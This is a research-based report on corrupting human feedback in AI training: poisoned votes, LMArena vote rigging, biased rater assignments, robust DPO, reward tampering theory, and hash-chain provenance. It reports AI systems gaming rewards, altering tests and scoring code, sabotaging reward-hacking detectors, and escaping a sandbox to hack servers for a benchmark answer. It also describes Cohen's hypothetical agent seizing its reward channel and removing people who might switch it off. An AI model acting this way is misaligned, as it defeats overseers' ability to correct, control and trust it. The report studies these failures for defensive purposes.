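Researchers also count different things as success. The 0.5% figure is for a reward model, and the 5% figure is for a finished AI model. No single percentage covers every case, so a developer who wants to know how many false labels a dataset can withstand has to specify who might submit them, what that person wants, and at which stage the damage would count.

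### Thumbs up for false claims

Developers might regard ordinary users' feedback as low-risk because these users have the least control. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether one user could make a model adopt false claims using only prompts and votes. The user could write a prompt that sometimes led the model to state a falsehood and then give that answer a thumbs up, but could not edit the answer.

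The main tests used Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and KTO, a training method that learns from ratings of single responses instead of comparisons between pairs. The attacker supplied 10% of the 2,000 training examples. The rest came from the UltraFeedback dataset, which stood in for honest users' feedback. The researchers then asked the trained model open questions and multiple-choice questions with one true and one false answer.

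| What the false votes promoted | Multiple-choice questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| An invented animal exists | False answer rose from 5% to between 51% and 65% | Model went back to its original answer |
| A false but plausible financial headline | False answer rose from 34% to 81% | Model went back to its original answer |
| Code that skips a security check | Insecure option reached 53% | Insecure code in 60% of solutions |

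The two false claims had almost no effect on answers to the open-ended questions, which are closer to how people use a chatbot, even with up to 2,000 false votes in a dataset of 5,000. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them false, the model gave poisoned answers 16% of the time. The insecure code result is more worrying. Hillel and colleagues suggest it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to make it believe something new.

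Attackers who could insert whole examples did far better than users. With the same 10% share, they got the model to choose the falsehood in 97% of multiple-choice questions and 93% of open-ended ones. Restricting people to prompts and votes therefore gives real but incomplete protection.

The attack was much weaker with DPO than with KTO. The poisoned answer appeared in responses to about 11% of multiple-choice questions and 5% of open ones. Hillel and colleagues nevertheless call this comparable to their main results.

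Their most striking claim is that the number of false votes matters more than the proportion. With 100 false votes about the headline among 10,000 honest examples, the model still chose it 73% of the time, probably because honest feedback about other subjects doesn't contradict the headline. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' minimum, which rises only when honest labels conflict with the attacker's aim. But a product like ChatGPT collects far more than 10,000 examples of feedback, and the model already chose the headline 34% of the time before any poisoning.

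It's also uncertain whether a few hundred votes from one account would reach a training run, because companies don't disclose how they filter such votes. Hillel and colleagues alerted major providers to the problem and note that commercial systems may have safeguards they could not evaluate.

### Rigged votes on Chatbot Arena

The best-studied public voting system for language models is Chatbot Arena, since renamed LMArena. A visitor enters a prompt, sees responses from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes and publishes a ranking that has considerable promotional value for developers.

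The votes can also become training data. LMArena (2025) states in its leaderboard policy that it offers model providers data for improving their models, including votes on their own models' answers. A dishonest vote could therefore mislead the public and later distort a model's training.

*Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (2024) estimated that if 10% of votes were dishonest, each of three test models would move more than four places in the ranking. Two groups then simulated attacks on an offline copy of about 1.7 million real votes.

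*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) comes from researchers at Google and four universities, who worked with the site's developers. They showed that hiding the models' names gives limited protection, because simple software could recognise a chosen model's responses with more than 95% accuracy. Moving the second-ranked model to first place took 696 dishonest votes, and moving the fifth-ranked model there took 3,127. Because the site picks models at random, an attacker would have had to enter about 45,000 prompts in the first case and about 206,000 in the second to get the chosen model often enough. Without any defences, the main expense would have been about $440 to build the software.

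*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) points out that the ratings all depend on one another, so a vote on any two models slightly changes the position of a third. An attacker could therefore use nearly every comparison instead of waiting for the model they want to promote to appear. Under ideal conditions, 20,000 such votes raised a model about ten places, compared with four when the attacker voted only in comparisons that included it. A more realistic simulation with 25 models produced average gains of three to five places.

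Min and colleagues also report that a few hundred votes can improve a ranking. They count every comparison as a vote, while the Google-led group counts only those that seem to involve the chosen model, so the totals are not directly comparable. In a later simulation, *InterPol* (2026) found that better recognition of anonymous models reduces the number of interactions an attacker needs.

A change at the top of the ranking is poor evidence of rigging, because the leading models are so close that chance can reorder them. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) reports that removing a handful of votes can change which models lead, and that rankings on other platforms, covering images, web design and search, are similarly fragile.

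### What the operators did

The two groups told Chatbot Arena about the problem in August and September 2024. In a note published with the Google-led work in January 2025, the site's operators wrote that they knew of no attempts to manipulate the ranking. This is only partly reassuring, because a careful attacker's votes would look much like those of a user with unusual preferences.

By May 2025, the safeguards LMArena listed included bot protection, an automated check on every chat and vote, a daily limit on votes from each IP address, and detection of malicious users. It also delayed publishing new rankings so that staff could deal with problems first. LMArena was still planning optional logins and further statistical checks.

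Such measures mostly make an attack more expensive. In Min and colleagues' simulation, suspending users who kept casting the same vote removed 80% of the gain from one simple attack. Discarding votes that contradicted the models' past results worked less well, and the stronger attacks in the simulation still gained at least six places in the ranking. The Google-led group found that publishing slightly inaccurate ratings makes some manipulators easier to detect but also gives honest readers a less accurate ranking. The group concedes that a wealthy attacker who hires many real people would be almost impossible to stop.

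Openness has drawbacks here as well. LMArena promised to publish all the votes behind its public ranking from July 2025, which lets outsiders recalculate the ranking and look for anomalies. But in Min and colleagues' realistic simulation, attackers who had past votes gained five places on average, while those who had only the published ratings gained three.

Another voting site, *3D Arena* (2025), ranks models that generate three-dimensional objects. It requires a login and compares each person's votes with the consensus. It flagged 31 of 8,096 users, using a threshold so strict that chance alone should produce fewer than one false alarm. So the 31 probably voted unusually, but some may have had unusual taste. The site treats the remaining users as authentic, although a dishonest voter who mostly agreed with the majority would pass this test.

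### Steering a model with honest ratings

All the attacks above rely on false judgments. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, asked whether the person who assigns the work could steer a model even if every rater answers truthfully. Suppose one rater is strict about medical advice and relaxed about politics, and another is the reverse. Giving each rater the subject they are strict about will produce more "unsafe" verdicts than swapping their tasks would, even though both raters answer truthfully and do the same amount of work.

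The test used existing datasets in which people had judged many of the same items. It simulated a coordinator who could see the raters' past judgments but not their current ones. The coordinator's assignments didn't change each rater's workload, the number of raters per item or, for the safety data, the demographic mix. A model then learned from only the judgments those assignments would have collected.

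In the first test, 104 people each judged the safety of three AI responses. The share of new responses that the model flagged as unsafe was 63 percentage points higher with steering than with assignments that ignored past judgments. A second split of the same data produced a rise of 5 points. Two designs with more people produced rises of 9 and 6 points, though the 6-point rise could be due to chance, since its 95% interval runs from −2.6 to 14.1. The 63-point result shows how large the effect can get, but it is not typical.

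The second dataset held 48 people's ratings of how hazardous scenes in videos looked, which the researchers converted to a 100-point scale. Steering raised the model's average prediction by 3.6 points or lowered it by 3.5, depending on the coordinator's aim, which left a gap of 7.0 points between the two steered models. When the researchers shuffled which past judgments went with which videos, the gap fell to about zero. The coordinator's influence therefore came from knowing what each person was strict about. Replacing raters' names with codes would not remove that influence as long as each person keeps the same code.

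One person's choices changed what the model learned, yet none of this feedback is corrupt by the definitions used so far. It has integrity, authenticity and display fidelity, and the raters gave their real opinions. It isn't preference poisoning either, because nobody added or altered any data. A vendor's project managers may well have the records of past work needed to influence the model this way. An investigator would find nothing wrong in the individual labels, and would need a record of who assigned each task and what they knew at the time.

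Assignments can also change a model's decisions by accident. In one design, models trained on different assignments, all made without regard to past judgments, disagreed with each other on 13% of decisions on average. Surprising decisions from a model are therefore weak evidence that a coordinator steered it.

The most successful remedy was to make half of the assignments by a public rule that didn't use past judgments. This shrank the gap between the two steered video models from 7.0 points to 2.8, and from 9.0 to 3.5 with a different type of model. Requiring each rater to judge a set number of items from each content group also helped with the videos, but not clearly with the AI responses. Correcting the models' scores against a separate set of judgments gave mixed results.

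### Training that tolerates false labels

Developers can also try to limit the damage during training. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) write in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* that earlier methods for RLHF and DPO mainly assume that labels are wrong at random or that preferences shift between groups of people. Random errors mostly weaken a preference, so training can partly compensate if the developer has a good estimate of the error rate, but an attacker's errors all push in the same direction. Kusaka and colleagues report that existing defences gave only limited protection in earlier experiments with deliberately reversed labels.

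Yang and colleagues propose a version of DPO designed for datasets with deliberately reversed labels. The developer first sets K, the largest number of false labels that the dataset might contain. The method calculates how far a reversed label on each pair could shift training, then discards the K pairs with the largest possible shift, without trying to identify which labels are false. A softer version keeps every pair but gives the most influential ones less weight.

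They prove a limit on how far an attack can push each training step away from what clean data would have produced:

(S + Kδ) / N + Kδ / (N − K)

S is the sum of the K largest possible shifts, δ is the next largest shift, and N is the number of pairs. The first term is the most that training can lose from discarding honest pairs, and the second is the largest effect the remaining false labels can have.

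The same reasoning gives a smaller limit, S / N, for ordinary DPO with no defence. The guarantee therefore doesn't show that discarding pairs is better than doing nothing, and Yang and colleagues say it does not rank methods. The loss from discarding honest pairs may be well below its theoretical maximum, so the argument for the method has to rest on experiments. In tests on three preference datasets, discarding pairs helped most when the false labels were concentrated among the most influential pairs. The softer version gave a more gradual trade-off between resisting the attack and keeping honest information.

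The theory assumes the same simplified models as the work on attacks, and the experiments that go beyond those assumptions are preliminary and use small models. The theory also considers only reversed labels, so it does not cover an attacker who adds new pairs or a coordinator who chooses among honest raters.

K is hard to set, because a developer who knew how many labels were false would already have done much of the work of finding them. If K is too low, the guarantee no longer holds. If a developer sets it at 5% of the data, about the share that Rando and Tramèr needed to corrupt a finished model, training loses the most influential pair in every twenty, even if nobody has tampered with the data.

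## Models that interfere with their own feedback

In the attacks described so far, a person decided which judgments to falsify. A model in training also influences the judgments that shape it, because raters judge its responses. Some models can also edit files and run programs while they train. If such a model could reach the software that stores or calculates its reward, training might teach it to change the score instead of doing the task better. This could happen without anyone intending it, because reinforcement learning makes behaviour more likely when a high score follows it, even if the behaviour raised the score artificially.

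### Hacking a reward, tampering with it and persuading a rater

Reward hacking means earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an agent (a program that chooses actions and learns from the results) trained on a boat-racing game. The agent circled a small lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly for points, and lost every race. The game counted the points correctly, but they were a poor measure of how well the agent raced.

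Reward tampering is a kind of reward hacking in which the model interferes with the process that produces or carries its reward. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues put agents in a simulated room where the distance between two blocks represented the reward. The agents were supposed to collect apples, but many learned to move the blocks.

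A model can also get a better judgment by misleading the person who makes it. In 2017 OpenAI used human feedback to train a simulated robot to grasp objects, but it learned to hold its hand in front of the object, which looked like a successful grasp from the camera's angle. The raters judged wrongly even though nothing had altered the video or their judgments. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that RLHF can also make a language model's answers more convincing to people even when the answers are false.

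These problems need different remedies. Locking the blocks away would stop the tampering, but access controls would not help with the boat or the robot hand. The boat needed to be trained on a better measure of success, and the people rating the robot hand needed a second camera angle.

### Learning from a reward that may be wrong

Everitt and colleagues treat all such failures as one mathematical problem. They call a reward corrupt whenever the agent receives something other than what its designers meant to give, so the term covers the boat race as well as tampering. In each state s, meaning each situation the agent can be in,

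observed reward(s) = C(s, true reward(s))

where C is a corruption function. If C returns the true reward unchanged, the channel works properly in that state. The agent receives only the observed reward, but its designers care about the true one.

Suppose a household robot receives a reward of 1 for standing in the shower and 0.2 for baking a cake. Water may have short-circuited its sensor, in which case the robot should bake. But the shower reading could also be right and the cake reading wrong, and the robot can't tell which is true from the rewards alone.

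The impossibility proof assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 1, and pairs each possible world with a mirror world. In the mirror world, the true reward in each state is one minus the original, and the corruption function cancels the difference. The agent observes the same rewards in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. Over 100 steps, its true rewards in the two worlds must add up to 100, so if it earns 90 in one, it earns only 10 in the other.

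Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, which is how much less true reward an agent gets than the best agent that knows which world it is in. If every combination of true reward and corruption is possible, any agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. They call this result unsurprising, since unlimited corruption leaves no connection between the observed reward and the true one. Anyone who claims to have solved the problem must therefore assume something about how the reward can be corrupted.

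Treating the observed reward as mere evidence about the true one doesn't help an agent that has no way to learn which readings are false. Everitt and colleagues show that such an agent can have an average regret of 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states not known to be safe. With 100 such states, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1. The result holds even if only a few states are corrupt, true rewards are plentiful, and the agent can reach any state and stay there.

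The agent can escape this result if it can learn about a state's reward without being in that state. The robot might ask someone in the kitchen whether it ought to be standing in the shower. Everitt and colleagues prove that an agent can learn all the true rewards if, for each state, at least one of two conditions holds:

- The agent can observe that state's reward from somewhere known to be safe.
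- It can observe the reward from more than 2q places, where q is the largest number of places that might be corrupt.

If q is 2, the second condition requires five places. At most two of them can give a false reading, so the other three form a correct majority.

To check a stored label, a developer likewise needs either a copy from a trusted system or enough copies from systems that don't fail together. If five raters' judgments are stored in one vendor's database, anyone who can write to that database could alter all five, so they don't count as five independent sources.

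The proof also assumes that errors depend on where the agent observes a reward from, rather than on what it is asking about. This is reasonable for a wet sensor or a compromised database, but not for a false belief that most people share. If most raters wrongly think ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, a majority vote will give the wrong answer.

When independent information isn't available, some randomness can limit the damage. Everitt and colleagues analyse an agent that finds many states with high observed rewards and picks one at random instead of always choosing the highest. If at most 0.1% of states are corrupt, its average regret is no more than about 0.06 per step under the same favourable assumptions. The method depends on good states far outnumbering corrupt ones.

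### Asking about one action while taking another

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind developed the idea of independent information into a training method called decoupled approval. A supervisor scores an action by how good it would be, including its later consequences, so the agent only has to choose the action with the highest approval, without planning for future rewards.

At each step, the algorithm draws two actions independently from the agent's current policy, the rule that gives each action its probability. The agent carries out one, and the supervisor scores the other. Training then makes the scored action more or less likely, depending on its score.

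Suppose an agent can either work or tamper with its feedback, and does each half the time. Working deserves an approval score of 1. Tampering deserves 0 but adds 10 to whatever score the system is recording at that moment. In ordinary training, that score is always for the action the agent has just taken, so working gets 1, tampering gets 10, and training favours tampering.

With decoupled approval, the agent's action does not affect which action the supervisor scores. When the supervisor scores working, the system records 1 or 11 equally often, for an average of 6. When the supervisor scores tampering, it records 0 or 10 equally often, for an average of 5. Working therefore averages 1 more than tampering, the same difference as if tampering were impossible.

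The general proof follows the same logic. If k is the action that the supervisor scores, the average update is

E[(δ(k) + c) ∇log π(k)] = E[δ(k) ∇log π(k)] + E[c] × E[∇log π(k)]

Here E means the average, δ(k) is the true approval for k, c is the amount that tampering adds, π(k) is the probability of choosing k, and ∇log π(k) is the change to the model that would make k more likely. The two terms on the right separate because the algorithm drew the two actions independently. The probabilities of all actions must add up to one, so the changes that would make each action more likely cancel out on average. The last factor is therefore zero, which leaves only the true approval.

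The proof assumes that tampering adds the same amount to the score whichever action the supervisor is scoring. If tampering replaced every score with a 10, the scores would contain no information. If it added 10 only when the supervisor scored tampering, tampering would average 5 and working would average 1, so the incentive to tamper would return. An intruder who changes only the labels on one medical topic corrupts the feedback selectively in this way.

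The supervisor's approval also has to be accurate. Uesato and colleagues assume that the supervisor knows the environment well enough that the action they approve of most is the best one in the long run. However, the supervisor doesn't have to recognise or penalise tampering, which is useful because a capable agent might tamper in ways that people would miss.

They tested the method in the room with the blocks. Small apples were worth 1 point each, and a large one behind a locked door was worth 10. They counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

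| How the agent trained | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reward that the agent could not alter | 6% | 14.8 |

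Q-learning estimates the value of each action, while policy-gradient methods such as PPO adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The agent in the last row had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% rate was presumably accidental. The better of the decoupled agents matched that rate.

Approval alone accounted for much of the improvement. Agents trained this way still tampered when they came across the blocks, but they made no special effort to create opportunities. Decoupling removed much of the remaining tampering.

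In an earlier test, the tampering detector caught every episode with tampering by a separate agent that had not trained against it. But an agent trained with the detector's penalty learned to tamper without setting off the detector, and did so in 46% of episodes. A detector's success against existing models is therefore weak evidence that it will work as part of the reward.

The table shows averages of two training runs, and the standard agent's tampering rate varied by about 20% between them. The approval scores came from a neural network that had learned the task with access to the true rewards, so the experiment did not test how well people can supply such scores.

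Chatbot ratings already have some of the protection that decoupling provides, because the rater normally judges text that can't run anything or reach the database. A model that works on a computer for hours during training has more opportunities to affect its own score. Decoupled approval would be harder to apply there, because someone would have to judge actions the model never carried out, without being able to observe their consequences.

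### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne argued in 2022 that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably tamper with its reward even if its designers could measure exactly what they wanted. Cohen explains the argument in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

In a thought experiment, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 to show how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and software reads the number and passes it to an agent as its reward. Two hypotheses explain every reward the agent has ever received: reward equals the number on the box, or reward equals the number the camera reads. Past data can't distinguish them because the two numbers have always been the same.

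The argument then needs several premises:

1. A very advanced agent forms hypotheses about where its reward comes from, at least as well as a person would. Cohen's reason is that an agent facing one unfamiliar task after another has to work out quickly what earns reward in each.
2. The agent plans rationally under uncertainty, so it will test a hypothesis when the answer is worth more than the test costs. Cohen has designed an agent for which this fails, but he expects it to hold for agents produced by normal progress in the field.
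3. The agent does not start out regarding the box hypothesis as far more plausible than the camera hypothesis. For a chess program this premise would probably fail, since "winning earns reward" is much simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that scores the game. An agent that already needs a detailed understanding of computers and cameras can form the second hypothesis with little extra effort.
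4. Testing the hypotheses is cheap. The agent could, for example, put a sheet of paper with another number on it between the box and the camera.
5. It is possible for the agent to gain lasting control over what the camera reads.

The paper test would refute the box hypothesis, because the reward would follow the number on the paper. An agent that maximises long-term reward would then try to keep the camera's reading high and remove anything that might interfere, including people who might switch it off. It would succeed only if it were capable enough to overcome their resistance.

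One of the hosts suggested showing the agent examples with paper in front of the camera and telling it that these don't count. Cohen replied that someone would have to send that message too, perhaps by pressing a button. The agent could then adopt the hypothesis that reward equals the camera's reading except when someone is pressing the button. Enough such exceptions might make the camera hypothesis so complicated that the agent never gives it much weight, and Cohen said he would like to see people investigate this.

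In human feedback, the rater's opinion corresponds to the box and the feedback channel to the camera. As long as the channel works, the data fit both the hypothesis that reward follows the rater's opinion and the hypothesis that it follows the record. Better security would make tests harder to run and control harder to gain, which weakens the fourth and fifth premises. The second hypothesis would remain just as plausible, because reward would still follow the record.

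Cohen and his hosts also discuss agents that might avoid the problem, such as ones that imitate people, avoid risk, or consider only immediate reward. Agents that consider only immediate reward resemble the approval agents in the room with the blocks, which still tampered, though less than the standard agent.

### Does reward become the goal?

Cohen's argument concerns an agent that chooses its actions to maximise reward. *Reward is not the optimization target* (Turner, 2022) argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce such agents. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it, but the trained model may never represent reward, let alone value it above everything else.

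Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. Each press strengthens whatever the robot was computing at the time, such as recognising rubbish and picking it up. Later the robot becomes capable enough to understand what the button does. If it pressed the button itself, it would strengthen its tendency to press buttons, and less rubbish would end up in the bin. A robot that had come to care about clearing rubbish would have a reason to leave the button alone.

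Turner compares selecting for reward with evolution, which selected people for leaving many descendants without making that their main goal. Selecting for reward also selects for everything that regularly accompanies it, so high rewards in training don't show that a model is pursuing reward. Turner uses "reward optimizer" to mean a model that would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

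Turner and Cohen may both be right, but about different systems. Some algorithms explicitly predict the reward from each possible action and choose the action with the highest prediction, which is close to what Cohen describes. Turner accepts that AIXI, a theoretical agent defined as a reward maximiser, would seize control of its reward, but he considers AIXI irrelevant to practice. A note added to Turner's essay in 2023 limits its argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, including PPO. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question on the same forum, the writer Gwern disagreed with Turner and held that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

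Language models complicate the objection because they have usually read a great deal about reward, and about AI systems that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. Training could therefore strengthen existing thoughts about reward. Turner's essay did not analyse this case. Since 2022, Turner has come to think reward-seeking is more likely, partly for this reason, but still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously.

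But a model can tamper with its feedback without having reward as a goal. Turner grants that an agent that happens to hit the button early in training would become more likely to hit it again, and recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent can understand the consequences. Something like this seems to have happened in the room with the blocks. The agent trained with approval and PPO tampered in 18% of episodes, three times the accidental rate, though such a simple system probably had no concept of reward. Developers therefore have reason to keep the feedback channel out of a model's reach whether or not reward becomes the model's goal.

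### What language models have done

Denison and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, published the best-known early test of whether a language model would interfere with its own feedback in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a version of Claude on a series of tasks in which it could earn reward dishonestly, beginning with flattery. They then gave it a task in which it could edit the file that defined its own reward, which it had never been trained to do. It edited the file in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee point out in *Alignment Tampering* (2026) that the reward files in these trials played no part in actual training.

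The experiment showed that a habit of minor cheating can extend to tampering, but it rarely did, even after training designed to encourage it. Turner thinks the low rate supports the objection. The model is several generations old, so the rate doesn't indicate how often current models would tamper.

In November 2025 Anthropic published a study in which researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic's production training that they knew to be vulnerable. The model learned to cheat, as they expected. It also began to misbehave in ways the training had not rewarded. When asked to help write software for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the software in 12% of cases. Standard safety training with chat-like prompts made it behave well in similar conversations, but not when it worked as an agent.

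The researchers had given the model the knowledge of how to cheat, so the 12% figure isn't an estimate for released models. But the result suggests that reward hacking could threaten feedback indirectly. If a model that had learned to cheat were helping to write training software, it might damage the checks on the feedback channel even if this didn't increase its own reward. The study also found that when the training instructions said cheating was acceptable in that setting, the model still cheated but was much less likely to misbehave elsewhere.

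Other reports concern tests of finished models. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, reported in 2025 that recent models had altered tests or scoring code and copied reference answers to score well. In July 2026, two OpenAI models being tested without their usual safeguards escaped their isolated environment. They broke into servers at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to get the solution to one test in a benchmark. This shows that current models can get past serious security barriers to reach an answer, but a single incident can't show how often they would try.

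A model that alters a test may be seeking reward, or it may be repeating a shortcut that worked in training, so this behaviour doesn't settle the dispute over models' goals. The model's written reasoning may not help much, because "this will get a higher reward" can be a loose way of saying "this will do well".

Nearly all of this evidence concerns automatic scoring, where a program runs tests or compares answers. There is no well-documented public case of a model altering stored human judgments to raise its own reward. Developers rarely publish how often their models try to interfere with scoring during training, or whether those models could reach the systems that hold human feedback. However, outside groups have begun to test how well developers monitor their models.

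### Good answers that carry a bias

A model might also influence its feedback without touching any software. If its best responses always share an irrelevant feature, raters who choose the best responses will choose that feature too. Hahm and colleagues, at the Korean university KAIST and MIT, call this "alignment tampering" and built a model to demonstrate it.

The researchers started with Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on responses written by another model. When a prompt contained a certain common phrase, their model learned to give either a helpful and safe answer that kept mentioning "AI", whether or not AI was relevant, or an unhelpful and harmful answer that didn't mention it. The researchers therefore put both the bias toward mentioning "AI" and its link with answer quality into the model themselves.

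Then they followed the usual RLHF steps. They took 5,120 prompts from Anthropic's public dataset and had the model write four responses to each. GPT-4.1, in place of human raters, ranked the responses by helpfulness and harmlessness. Each preference pair used the highest-ranked response as the chosen one and the lowest-ranked as the rejected one.

In 41.21% of the pairs, the chosen response mentioned AI and the rejected one did not, while the reverse was true in only 0.12%. GPT-4.1 chose the responses that mentioned AI because they were better answers, not because they contained the word. When the researchers showed it pairs with similar content, it chose the version without "AI" in 79.4% of cases.

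A reward model trained on these pairs learned to favour the word "AI" itself. Given new pairs with similar content, it scored the version that mentioned AI higher 76.9% of the time. The researchers then trained the original model further, either with PPO against this reward model or with DPO directly on the pairs. Before this training, 19.4% of its responses to 500 prompts mentioned AI. After training with either method, all of them did. GPT-4.1 also judged the responses to be better than before, so a developer who looked only at quality would have seen an improvement.

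To check that this didn't depend on using a model as the judge, Hahm and colleagues recruited 20 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. Each person read 50 prompts with four responses apiece and picked the best and worst response to each. They picked a biased response as best and an unbiased one as worst in 36.05% of cases, and did the reverse in 1.31%. People did the reverse more often than GPT-4.1 did, but they still favored biased responses by about 27 to 1.

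The effect also appeared when the researchers built models with nine biases other than the harmless word, including sexism, promotion of brands such as Nike, and a tendency to argue for the model's own preservation. They tested these with best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes several responses and the reward model selects one. All nine biases became more common as the number of responses grew.

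The trigger phrase wasn't necessary either. In a version that behaved the same way on all prompts, the share of biased responses rose from 45.4% with one response to 97.2% with the best of 16. The increase depended on the link between bias and quality. When biased responses were only slightly better, the share rose from 11.0% to 33.2%, and when the two kinds were about equally good, it didn't rise.

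Hahm and colleagues also used the biased pairs to train reward models for two ordinary models without this link. The share of biased responses rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. Biased feedback can therefore affect an ordinary model, but the rise to 100% seems to have depended largely on the model the researchers had prepared.

None of the remedies tested removed the bias without also limiting the improvement in quality. Replacing the biased reward model didn't help. Four reward models from other developers gave higher scores to text without the word when the content was similar, but using them to select responses still increased the bias, because the prepared model rarely wrote a good response without the word.

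Three reward models designed to resist reward hacking did little better. With WARM, the bias rate still reached 1.00. InfoRM and RRM kept it to at most 0.59 and 0.67 respectively, but the models trained with them won only 64% and 70% of comparisons with the starting model, compared with more than 90% with WARM.

After each round of training, the researchers also collected new judgments and retrained the reward model. The bias grew as strongly in the second and third rounds as in the first, and more slowly in the fourth. In the fifth round it largely stopped growing, but quality also improved more slowly. By then most new pairs had the word in both responses, so the labels no longer favoured it.

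Detection was only partly successful. The prepared model's responses to a triggering prompt fell into two distinct groups, one with high rewards and one with low. A statistical test for this pattern flagged 50 of 200 prompts for this model and two for an ordinary one. The trigger was the most common phrase in the flagged prompts. But when used to identify individual triggering prompts, the test had a false positive rate of 56%, which Hahm and colleagues consider too high for practical use.

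The problem in "alignment tampering" is that a preference label shows which response won but not why. Despite its name, alignment tampering isn't reward tampering as defined here, because the model did not interfere with the process that recorded the judgments, and nobody altered a record. Integrity, authenticity and display fidelity could all hold, and the raters could be right about which response was better. The model didn't need to know that it was in training.

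Hahm and colleagues say it is an open question whether this happens in ordinary training. They cite some indirect evidence that it could, such as a finding that reward models trained to favour true statements can pick up a political leaning. Someone could also create the link deliberately by planting suitable examples in the data used before RLHF. That person would not need access to the feedback channel, because honest raters would strengthen the bias.

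Comparing the stored labels with the submitted ones would not reveal the problem in such a case. A developer would have to look for features that are much more common in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones. In this experiment, counting the word "AI" would have been enough, if the developer had kept the rejected responses and thought to look for that word.

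## Provenance records and integrity checks

Comparing stored labels with submitted ones can expose changes such as the reversed warfarin label or an edit made through the flaw in Label Studio. That comparison requires a provenance record, an account of where a piece of data came from, who produced it and what anyone has done to it since. The record must be harder to alter than the label, because an intruder who can write to the database that holds the labels can also change an ordinary log kept there.

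### A chain of three records

A hash function turns data of any length into a short code. SHA-256, a widely used one, produces 256-bit codes, and changing one letter of the input gives a very different code. Nobody has found a practical way to make two different inputs with the same SHA-256 code.

In a hash chain, each code depends on the new record and on the code before it:

code(n) = H(code(n − 1), record(n))

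Here H is the hash function and n is the record's place in the chain. In a toy version with two-digit codes, each judgment is represented by the pair's number plus 1 if the rater chose A, or plus 2 if the rater chose B. To get the next code, we multiply the previous code by 5, add the judgment's number, and take the remainder after dividing by 97. The chain starts from 0.

| Record | Judgment | Original code | Code if record 1 becomes B |
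|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Warfarin pair, rater chose A (11) | 11 | 12 |
| 2 | Second pair, rater chose B (22) | 77 | 82 |
| 3 | Third pair, rater chose A (31) | 28 | 53 |

If an intruder changes the first label to B but leaves the stored codes alone, anyone who recalculates the first code gets 12 instead of 11 and knows something is wrong. If the intruder replaces that code too, the second one no longer matches, so the intruder must recalculate the rest of the chain, which then ends in 53. A developer who recorded the original final code, 28, when the batch closed will see the mismatch.

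The developer can also use the chain to detect missing or reordered records. Deleting record 2 would give a final code of 86, and swapping records 2 and 3 would give 64. Deleting record 3 would leave a valid chain of two records, so the developer could detect the deletion only by knowing the final code or how many records to expect.

With only 97 possible codes, an intruder could quickly find another set of records whose final code is 28. SHA-256 has too many possible codes for this search to be feasible. But the final code alone doesn't show which record changed. To find out, the developer needs a second copy of the records or of their individual codes.

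### Labels that were false from the start, and chains with one owner

If a bribed rater chooses B for the warfarin pair, the chain records that choice like any other label, and every later check succeeds. The same happens when a rater misreads a response, the page cuts off half of it, or a malicious script submits the label. The chain protects a label only after it is entered, so it makes false labels as hard to change as true ones.

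It also gives no protection against someone who controls every copy. If a vendor stores the records, the codes and the only note of the final code, an employee with enough access can change record 1, recalculate the chain and replace 28 with 53, leaving no copy that conflicts with the new version.

The vendor can prevent an intruder from secretly rewriting older records by regularly sending its latest code to someone else, such as the customer. If it did so every hour, an intruder could secretly rewrite only the records that had arrived since the last code was sent. The customer can hold the code without seeing the labels. This makes the log tamper-evident, provided that nobody can alter both the vendor's chain and the customer's copy of the codes.

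### Signatures and the people who hold the keys

A digital signature can show who made a record, which a hash alone can't do because anyone can calculate one. Software produces the signature from the record's hash and a private key that the signer keeps secret. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this record.

A signature's value as evidence about a judgment depends on where the signing key is kept. If the vendor's server signs each label on arrival, the signature ties the label to the server and exposes later changes, but it doesn't show that a particular rater made the choice. If the rater's device signs the label, an engineer at the vendor can't forge one in the rater's name without the key. Malicious software on the device could still sign a choice the rater never made, and an account owner could give the key to someone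 else along with the account.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), a paper from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), treats a signature as a claim by an identified party. Recipients first decide whether they trust that party and then check the signature. If a claim proves false, they can trust the party less. Suppose a vendor signs a statement that pharmacists judged every pair of responses about medicines. The developer can hold the vendor to that statement, but the signature would be valid even if the statement were false.

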